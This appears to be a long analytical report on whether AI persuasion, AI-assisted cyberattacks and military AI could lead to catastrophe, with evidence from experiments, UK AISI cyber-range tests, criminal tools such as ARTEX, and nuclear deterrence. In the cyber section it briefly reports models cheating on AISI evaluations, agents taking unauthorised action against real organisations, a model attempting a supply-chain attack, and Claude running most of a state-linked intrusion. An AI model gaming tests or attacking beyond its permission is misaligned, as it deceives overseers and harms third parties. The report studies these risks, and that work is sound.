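About a third of the effect in Rand's US experiment remained after a month, as did 36% to 42% of the effect in the 2025 experiments on UK issues. The 2026 contest with human experts had the longest follow-up. Five to ten months after a single conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

This decay protects a society better against slow dangers than fast ones. A government may have only weeks to contain an outbreak, so a change of opinion that fades by the following year would still last long enough to do harm. Climate policy takes decades, so a propagandist would have to keep renewing the effect. Nobody yet knows how repeated conversations over several years would affect opinion.

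#### From opinions to actions

Someone can change their mind without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, under their own names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. AI changed the opinions of people who had disagreed, but it mainly got signatures from people who already sympathised.

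For a pandemic, this suggests that AI might do more to get people who already distrust vaccines to join a protest or avoid a clinic than to create new sceptics. But signing a petition takes almost no effort, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues list vaccination among the more serious decisions that researchers still need to test.

All these experiments are weakened by their artificial conditions. Participants were paid, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that in Rand's studies they knew the AI would try to persuade them. Nobody argued for the other side during the conversation. Outside a survey, few people will spend fifteen minutes talking to a stranger's chatbot about immigration.

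#### The same tool against conspiracy theories

Conversations with AI have led people to adopt conspiracy beliefs in some experiments and to give them up in others. A health ministry could use AI persuasion as easily as a troll farm could. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford quotes the psychologist Gordon Pennycook, who has used chatbots to debunk conspiracy theories and says that people usually like the experience.

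Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the contest would be even, because honest campaigners will not impersonate people or invent crowds, and platforms reward outrage and fear over patient explanation. Their argument is persuasive for public feeds but less so for private conversation, where facts and evidence changed opinions more than emotional or moral appeals did. People defending a vaccine have plenty of facts and mainly need to get others into conversation.

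### Trust and the liar's dividend

Most of the experiments measured agreement with a policy or a candidate. But propaganda would make a pandemic response fail by lowering trust in governments and health authorities. A chatbot could change someone's view of housing policy without making them trust the health ministry any less.

The liar's dividend, in which a guilty person dismisses real evidence as fake, could lower trust without persuading anyone of a particular falsehood. Suppose a hospital worker leaks footage of an outbreak that local officials want to hide. Once the public knows that AI can produce such footage, the officials can call it a deepfake, and most viewers can't check. This can work even if no fake exists, so the limits on reach don't apply. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some propagandists may even welcome exposure, because each campaign that investigators uncover gives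 people another reason to doubt what they see next.

General doubt could also do good, if it sends people back to news outlets that check their facts and answer for their mistakes. The catastrophic version of the argument depends on two steps that researchers have not shown: that doubt spreads from a politician's scandal to a public health warning, and that people then act on that doubt.

### From changed minds to a failed response

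Whether a change in belief cripples a society depends on how close the society already was to failing. Vaccination is a simple example. If each infected person would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak starts to shrink once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/*R*, which is 80% when *R* = 5. This assumes that people mix evenly and that the vaccine blocks infection completely.

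Suppose that propaganda puts off 3% of people. If 82% would otherwise have accepted the vaccine, coverage drops to 79% and the outbreak continues. If 95% would have accepted it, containment still succeeds, and if 60% would have, containment would have failed anyway. The same campaign can therefore be decisive or nearly irrelevant, and we can't tell which from experiments on persuasion alone.

The experiments allow a rough estimate. If hostile chatbots held one conversation each with a tenth of a country, and people's willingness to be vaccinated moved as far as their opinions did in the contest with human experts, the national average would be about 1.3 points lower at first and 0.2 points lower some months later. Both assumptions favor the propagandist. A shift of that size could push a country past the threshold if it was already close, but it would not stop a country with a working health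 service and a broadly willing public from responding. The estimate doesn't cover a chatbot that most of the country consulted every day, which could have a larger effect.

COVID-19 is limited evidence of how much AI contributes to vaccine refusal. Recommender systems helped spread vaccine conspiracy theories, but some people who refused a vaccine would have heard the same rumours from friends. The pandemic also provides little direct evidence about AI-written propaganda, because the mass vaccination campaigns of 2021 came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and people wrote nearly all of the false material.

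Climate policy presents the same problem over a longer period. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen themselves note that climate misinformation has a long history and often comes from those who do the most damage. Even people who understood the science perfectly might resist paying now for benefits that arrive decades later, many of them in other countries. AI could make agreement harder, but it is difficult to find a decision that went wrong because of it.

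War differs from both because far fewer people make the decisions. Propaganda could make a settlement unpopular or a war popular. False information that reaches commanders in a nuclear crisis is a separate danger.

### Could information warfare be a catastrophe in itself?

Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford University, has argued that AI propaganda could stop a society from responding to a catastrophe. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lin (2019) makes two claims about what he calls cyber-enabled information warfare. The weaker claim is that such warfare multiplies the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change, because people who can't agree on the facts can't deal with either. This is the risk-factor argument in the four steps above, and the *Bulletin* adopted similar language for its Doomsday Clock.

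The stronger claim is that information warfare has become "an existential threat in its own right". Lin describes a "global information dystopia" in which logic, truth and reality no longer support democratic government, and civilisation as we know it collapses even without a pandemic or a bomb.

The dystopia would be an existential catastrophe only if it covered the world and were practically impossible to leave. Both conditions look doubtful. Governments that spread lies still need accurate information to run power stations and feed cities, and a state whose leaders could no longer tell truth from falsehood would be at a disadvantage against rivals who could. The Enlightenment values that Lin wants to protect arose in societies that lacked them, so although losing them would be terrible, it isn't obvious why they could never arise again.

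History also gives some reason to be cautious about this kind of alarm. In a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, Alicia Wanless, who studies how societies handle information, compares 2025 with 1625, and her host Jon Bateman remarks that people often cast a new technology as the threat. The comparison can't prove that AI is harmless, because AI, unlike the printing press, can hold conversations.

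Lin's case is stronger if information warfare leads to something else that lasts. Schroeder and colleagues describe one such path, in which swarms spread doubt about electoral commissions and courts until the public accepts "emergency" measures such as a postponed election. A ruler who gained power this way might then keep it through censorship, surveillance and other means. But the permanence would come from those means, and information warfare would again be a risk factor. Lin's later claim was narrower. In testimony to Congress, reported in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Congressional testimony* (2021), he called information warfare an existential threat to US society and democracy. The loss of democracy in one country would not necessarily destroy humanity's future.

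### How far the evidence reaches

| Step | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes persuasive or false content cheaply | Documented | Propagandists' use of ChatGPT; deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns |
| The content reaches many people | Documented in a few cases | Level-five Russian operation, mostly without AI-made content |
| It changes beliefs | Tested | Experiments with tens of thousands of paid participants |
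| It lowers trust in authorities | Unshown | Plausible mechanisms, including the liar's dividend |
| The change cripples a society's response | Unshown | No catastrophe response that failed because of AI propaganda |

The grades for reach and belief come from different kinds of AI use, so we can't simply combine them. The operation with the widest known reach depended on duped employees, schools and real news outlets, and used AI mainly for paperwork. The chatbots that changed the most minds talked to people whom researchers had paid to listen.

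## How much damage can AI-assisted cyberattacks do?

Researchers can measure cyberattacks more directly than propaganda, because a break-in either succeeds or fails and usually leaves traces. By December 2026 they had good evidence that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could break into computer networks unaided. They also knew that criminals and states were using such agents. The damage these attacks could do is much harder to estimate, because nobody has yet traced mass deaths to a cyberattack of any kind.

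### What AI does in an intrusion

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages. The attackers first look for targets and for weaknesses in the systems those targets expose to the internet. Then they get in, perhaps with a stolen password. One ordinary account rarely gives them enough access, so they collect more passwords, gain wider permissions and move from machine to machine until they reach what they came for. Finally, they copy the data, encrypt it for ransom, or damage the system. They may also leave themselves a way back in.

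AI can now do most of the work at every stage of a cyberattack. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, noticed that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. According to Knutsson's *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*, Claude mapped the victims' networks, found weaknesses, collected passwords, sorted the stolen data by value and wrote up the operation for later use. Investigators estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people approved the major decisions. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or mistook public information for secrets.

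### Tests on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models can carry out attacks without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, has built a series of them. It also sets shorter exercises that each test a single skill. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models completed apprentice-level exercises about half the time, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience.

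Real attacks require many such skills in sequence. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, spread over about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, and that the next best model completed 16. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the model began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

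AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, at an 80% success rate. The revision raised the estimated growth from nearly threefold a year to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. An independent firm, Lyptus Research, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

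These estimates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. AISI notes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that only six of its exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and that it timed real people on just over a third of the set. The exercises are self-contained, and AISI limits how much text a model may process on each. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate what length of task they can complete. It also found that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so a recorded success may not reflect the skill AISI wanted to measure.

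In May 2026 AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Again there were no defenders, and the model started inside the network. "Cooling Tower" is more relevant to physical damage because it simulates a seven-step attack on industrial controls, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

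#### The hardest range

AISI then spent five months building "Zero Energy", a test network that it predicted no model released in 2026 would solve, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research domains, signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and runs automated protection on its machines. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it contains no deliberate way in.

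AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 15.4 hours or less, and the median cost was $168. Both Astra models did original security research during the simulation, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

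AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended, although they still had no password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports that one of Windows' built-in protections was off, the software lacked recent security updates, and the network had no cloud services or real users. So the test was easier than an attack on a well-run company with a security team on duty.

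Many organisations, however, have no such team. Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks on their own. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI described its result as "a floor, not a ceiling" because it believes the models can do more than it saw.

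The price may matter as much as the success rate. At $168 a run, one attempt on each of 100,000 similar networks would cost about $17 million, which many states and some criminal groups could afford. A shortage of skilled people has always limited large campaigns, and nobody could have hired enough of them to attack that many companies by hand.

Tests on real products show more variation. The security firm Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, "elite", in these tests.

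### Criminals and spies

Attackers outside the laboratory have so far relied on cheaper models and older techniques. In July 2026 an anonymous programmer released ARTEX, a free program that lets AI models carry out the stages of an intrusion, supposedly for companies that want to test their own defences. Criminals and spies were using it by August. On 13 November the FBI warned that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. ARTEX has no model of its own, and the FBI found that attackers most often connected it to Chinese models, partly because they are cheap. The programmer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies still circulate.

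A Chinese-speaking attacker used Claude and the AI hacking tool ARTEX against three large South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. South Korean police also arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX, and stealing about 8.2 million records, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

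The most ambitious known attack went through ConnectWise, an American company whose backup service other businesses use. Microsoft attributed it to a group aligned with China. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 of the service's customers, whereas NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes that many attempted sign-ins. The lower reading is probably right, because iAfrica also describes attempts and adds that the security firm Huntress had identified at least 162 compromised customers, about 7% of those attempted. That success rate is low by the standards of AISI's ranges, but an attacker who can try thousands of targets at once can still compromise many of them.

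AI-assisted cyberattacks appear to be increasing quickly in Britain. The National Cyber Security Centre learned of more of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the rise may be because victims have learned what to look for. In the same month, an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, to take services offline, although pensions and benefits were still paid as normal. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI appeared to have enabled the attack. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the government has not named the tools and is still investigating.

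The NCSC found that these attackers exploit familiar weaknesses. They use default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. An ordinary attacker could have done the same, but AI has made the work faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is partly reassuring, since basic precautions still help. It also means that the damage recorded by the end of 2026 came mostly from models well behind those that solved AISI's hardest range.

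AI agents have also acted without an attacker directing them. AISI disclosed that during a routine test in 2026, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had tried to attack a software supply chain.

### Breaking codes

Cryptography protects nearly everything discussed so far. Encryption keeps data secret, and a digital signature lets a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. A flaw in a widely used cryptographic method would endanger almost everyone at once, not just one company's customers.

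In early December 2026, AI companies and the US National Security Agency warned that AI could undermine the defences of online banking, government information and national infrastructure. The agency called the companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to the systems that protect important information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how serious these discoveries are. If one of them affected a widely used method of protecting information, engineers would have to replace that method in billions of devices, some of which can't receive updates.

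### Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

In 2022, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thought the arguments that AI favours attackers were persuasive but disputed. Both sides now have much better evidence.

One advantage defenders have is that a software maker can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and fixing a flaw stops every attacker from using it. A British government project that uses advanced AI to search official code found hundreds of possible flaws in its pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. If defenders' AI becomes good enough to find nearly all the flaws that an attacker's AI would find, well-maintained software could become safer than before.

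Defenders can go further and prove that certain flaws are absent. In formal verification, somebody writes a mathematical proof that a program has a given property, and a computer checks each step. People have rarely done this because it takes so much work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 20 person-years. AI models that can prove mathematical theorems could greatly reduce that work. But a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to state, and it doesn't protect against leaked passwords, which ARTEX's users exploit along with other weaknesses.

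Defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers, which Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls an "inconvenient truth", according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. A hospital that let an AI agent shut down suspicious machines by itself would have to accept that it might one day shut down the wrong ones, whereas attackers don't care what they break. Chismon therefore expects AI-enabled attacks to grow, while automated defence may struggle to keep up. Installing a fix also takes much longer than writing one. The NCSC wants organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, but parts of the energy industry still run systems never meant to connect to the internet, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

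The damage depends heavily on who has the best models, and when. Closed models run on their developers' computers, so the developers can refuse requests and ban users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-weight models offer no lasting protection of this kind, because anyone can download and alter them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models in July 2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

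This delay gives defenders a head start if they have access to the closed models and use them. A large software company can find and repair many flaws in five months, but a water utility with three IT staff and twenty-year-old control software probably can't, and repairs for that software may not exist. The balance between offence and defence therefore differs between organisations. AI seems likely to make the best-run systems safer and the worst-run ones much easier to attack, and the NCSC already sees the gap between them widening. A society's safety then depends on how many of its essential services rely on the worst-run systems.

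### The worst cyber events so far

NotPetya was probably the most expensive cyberattack in history. Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread by itself between companies, disabled their computers, and halted ports run by the shipping company Maersk around the world. It also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, which shows how poorly its makers controlled it. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, or roughly 0.012% of world output that year. Maersk reinstalled some 45,000 computers in about ten days. Nobody has linked a death to the attack with any confidence.

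In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated the direct loss to America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Within ten days, about 99% of the affected installations of the software were working again. An attacker who gained control of such an update could do harm on the same scale, and might make recovery slower by erasing data.

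Cyberattacks on health care have contributed to deaths. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, which analyses blood samples for several large London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 procedures. A year later King's College Hospital confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was among the causes.

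None of these events needed AI, and all of them ended with people repairing or replacing the machines. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, warned of a cyberattack as destructive as the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Cuthbertson (2025) observed in *Why the record-breaking number of cyberattacks could be a prelude* that, thirteen years later, none had come close. This record is less comforting than it would have been before 2026, because few people could carry out the most difficult attacks and AI may soon enable many more to do so. But the record also reflects society's ability to recover, which doesn't depend on attackers being scarce.

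Insurers have tried to estimate how bad a larger event might be. In *Business Blackout* (2015), Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge imagined malware that damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. They put the cost to the American economy at between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. In 2023 Lloyd's estimated that an attack on a major payments system could cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the $3.5 trillion figure is an average over several levels of severity. It is less than 1% of the world's output over five years. A loss of that size would at worst cause a severe recession, from which economies would recover.

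### What a lasting blackout would require

Electricity is the most plausible target for an attack that does more than economic damage, because water, food, communications and hospitals all depend on it. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours.

Grid operators can recover even from a total blackout, using a procedure called a black start. A few power stations, often hydroelectric ones, can start without outside electricity, and each sends power down a line to start a larger station. The operators build up several separate areas of working grid, called islands, keep supply and demand equal in each, and then join them together. In April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power because of a technical failure, not a cyberattack,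 and had nearly all of it back by the following morning.

An attacker who wanted a blackout to last for months would have to destroy equipment, not just switch it off. Large transformers would be the hardest to replace, since manufacturers build them to order and delivery can take two years or more. But utilities keep some spares, and many of the devices that protect grid equipment from damage work independently of the computers that control it.

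| What the attacker would have to do | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| Enter many power companies' networks at about the same time | Tested on one simulated company at a time; documented for customers of a single supplier |
| Get from office computers to the controls of power equipment | Documented in Ukraine, without AI; an AI model has attacked simulated industrial controls, with no defenders |
| Destroy equipment that takes months or years to replace, at many sites | Unshown; American researchers wrecked one generator by remote command in a 2007 experiment |
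| Stop engineers from restoring power by hand | Unshown beyond a few hours |
| Do all of this on several continents, and keep doing it | Unshown |

AI might make the middle steps easier. Every grid is different, and an attacker must learn how a particular grid works before doing lasting harm to it. Until now, that has taken a team of specialists months or years. An AI model that could read a utility's stolen engineering documents and plan an attack from them would remove much of this obstacle. After December's result, it would be rash to assume that such a model is decades away. The model would still have to overcome equipment that no computer network controls, and engineers who can disconnect the rest from the network.

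It is unclear how many people would die if an attack shut down a country's power grid for months. In 2008 a US congressman asked William Graham, who led an official commission on electromagnetic pulse attacks, about a novel in which a year without power leaves only a tenth of Americans alive. Graham thought the figure was in the correct range, although he said that nobody had experience of losing so much infrastructure. Hurricane Maria has since provided a partial precedent. It destroyed most of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and reconnecting the last customers took about eleven months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that there were 2,975 excess deaths in the months after the storm, about 0.1% of the population. That figure includes deaths from every effect of the storm, not just the loss of power.

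A blackout across many regions could have a far higher toll than Puerto Rico's experience suggests, because Puerto Rico had help from the mainland, and a country whose neighbours had also lost power would have no such help. But even if Graham's figure held for the whole United States, more than 95% of the world's people would survive, most of them with their power stations intact. Ukraine has also kept working through years of Russian missile and drone strikes on its grid, which have done more physical damage than any hacker has. A cyberattack would cause an existential catastrophe only if it disabled nearly every industrial region for so long that none could help the others, and the survivors then never managed to rebuild. There is no evidence for either step, although a long blackout might still be one of several causes of a cascading collapse.

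### Does cyberattack matter only between states?

In the 2022 diagram, cybersecurity raises existential risk only by making states more ready to fight. This is now clearly too narrow an account of who does damage. Seven suspects in South Korea allegedly robbed more than 90 organisations, and the FBI believes that ARTEX lets people with little expertise run several complex campaigns at once.

Most attackers have little reason to cause damage on an existential scale. Most criminals want money, and they can't collect a ransom from a society that has stopped functioning. AI probably won't change this. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. States have the patience to study a rival's grid for years and might have a motive to destroy it in a war, but even they usually want enough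 of the rival's society to survive that they can govern it or trade with it.

There are at least two exceptions. One is a small group that wants mass death. Such a group might once have lacked the skill to attack anything important, but AI could supply it. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, listed attacks on critical infrastructure by "rogue actors" among the potentially catastrophic risks her agency tracks, according to CBS News. The group would probably do more harm by stealing information about a dangerous pathogen than by causing a blackout. The cyberattack would then be a step toward a biological attack, and the danger would depend on what the group could build.

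Criminals could also weaken the response to a catastrophe they did not cause. In May 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, a gang disabled the computers of Ireland's public health service. The gang handed over the decryption key within a week, but full recovery took about four months. Doctors went back to paper records and the vaccination programme continued. Health services might not manage so well in a deadlier pandemic, with AI agents attacking laboratories and hospitals in dozens of countries. The diagram therefore needs an edge from cyberattacks to a weaker response to every other danger, and that edge should not pass through relations between states. The effect looks modest on present evidence, because every health service that criminals have attacked so far has recovered.

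Cyberattacks could still lead to catastrophe more quickly by starting a war. Breaking into the computers that warn governments of a nuclear attack and carry their launch orders could cause a catastrophe within an hour, and states have by far the strongest reasons to do it.

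## Does AI make nuclear war more likely?

Researchers considered nuclear war a possible cause of existential catastrophe long before most of them worried about AI. If AI makes nuclear war more likely, it raises existential risk even if it never cripples a pandemic response or causes blackouts across several continents. The size of the effect depends on how much AI changes the chance of war and on whether a nuclear war could destroy humanity's long-term potential.

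### Nuclear winter

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen link nuclear war to extinction through nuclear winter. Burning cities would produce huge amounts of soot. If the fires were intense enough, the soot would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and block sunlight for years. The cold would ruin harvests even in countries that had not been bombed.

In 2022 Xia, Robock and colleagues modelled a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. They estimated that the world's crops would yield about 90% fewer calories within four years, and that more than five billion people could starve.

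Other scientists dispute the amount of soot, and no experiment can settle the question. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that little of the soot would rise so high. Robock and others replied that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn.

Even the estimate of five billion deaths is far short of extinction, since around three billion people would survive and countries such as Australia and New Zealand could probably still grow enough food for themselves. A permanent collapse of civilisation is harder to rule out. Survivors would have books, tools and scrap metal, but they would lose the trade in fuel and fertiliser that modern farming depends on, and they might fight over what was left. Ord's view that nobody has given a solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilisation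 still seems right. Nuclear war is therefore only a possible existential catastrophe, but it would almost certainly leave humanity less able to survive the next disaster.

### What deters a first strike

Nuclear powers deter each other mainly by making sure they could retaliate. They hide some of their weapons in submarines or on trucks, so that an enemy who strikes first can't destroy them all. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls this a secure second strike and warns that states are adopting AI quickly without considering its effect on deterrence.

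*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the logic in a formula. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of attacking. The attacker breaks even when the prize, *V*, satisfies *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = 0. The smallest prize worth attacking for is therefore:

*V** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

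Suppose *D* is 1,000 and *I* is negligible. If the first strike has a 1% chance of success, the prize must be worth 99,000. At 50%, it need only be worth 1,000, and at 90%, about 111. Anything that makes a disarming strike look more feasible therefore weakens deterrence sharply.

The formula also holds only if a state that waits is safe. But a leader who expects an attack within the hour may strike even when the odds are poor. AI could therefore make war more likely either by raising *π* or by convincing a government that its enemy is about to attack.

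### Intrusions into warning and command systems

An intruder might start a nuclear war just by blinding a warning satellite or interrupting the link between a president and the missile crews. The country attacked could mistake this for the start of a first strike and decide to use its weapons before it lost them. Even an intruder who only wanted information might cause this reaction, as in the cybersecurity dilemma.

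AI agents can already break into well-protected simulated company networks. Nuclear command networks are more isolated and their defences are secret, so nobody outside a few governments can say how much harder these networks would be to break into. AI agents have also attacked real organisations without permission during a routine British test. A government might therefore face an intrusion that its rival never ordered.

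Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command systems. She says a malfunctioning program could exceed its instructions, and the country attacked would struggle to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Sisson and other American and Chinese experts think leaders might have only minutes to decide, according to the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

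Drones could do the same damage physically. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that autonomous weapons could knock out command centres, or the nuclear weapons themselves, unusually fast. The closest example so far is from June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia and damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said that AI helped to guide drones that lost their signal. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which suggests that states can tolerate some attacks on their nuclear forces. But the bombers were only a small part of Russia's arsenal, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with.

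### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Missile submarines are hard to find because radio waves and light travel poorly through seawater. Navies search for them mainly by sound, and the sea is noisy. On land, armies hide mobile missiles among ordinary trucks and in tunnels and forests. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied pilots flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and investigators could not confirm that the pilots had destroyed any.

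AI might help with both searches because it can examine far more satellite images and sonar recordings than human analysts can, and combine faint clues from different sensors. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI could help but does not demonstrate it, and there is no public evidence that AI has located a hidden missile submarine.

An attacker would also have to find nearly all of a country's submarines at about the same time. If eight were at sea, and the attacker had an independent 90% chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 43% chance of destroying all eight. A single surviving American submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each. Countries with small arsenals have much more to fear, since an attacker would have fewer targets to find.

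The defender can respond with decoys, quieter engines or more weapons, but only slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new Columbia-class submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy expects to use the class until late in the century. If AI made them detectable in 2035, replacing them might take decades.

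The mere fear of detection could be dangerous much sooner. A government that doubts its submarines are safe may build more warheads, or plan to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack, which makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

### Decision time and trust in machines

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. After officers detect it, check the warning and reach the president, perhaps ten minutes remain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that competition in military AI will shorten crises further and may tempt governments to delegate the decision to launch.

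In principle, AI could instead give the president more time to think. If it checked a warning in one minute instead of five, the president would have four more minutes. That benefit disappears if rivals use the same technology to act faster. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, says that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions.

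People have kept false alarms from escalating by distrusting their machines. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more and reported a malfunction. He was right; the satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. Petrov also had reason to suspect the system because he knew it was new. An officer who receives a fluent AI-written assessment, with no sign of how uncertain the underlying data are, may find it harder to doubt.

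#### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, American forces prepared to act against a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false report that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were in the air, when officials examined the report more closely.

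The reformatting may have mattered as much as the original mistake. Officers assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence in a standard report, and nothing about this one suggested otherwise. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that one source told CNN of other such errors in the intelligence services, and that several said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that American agencies have no single standard for checking what AI produces.

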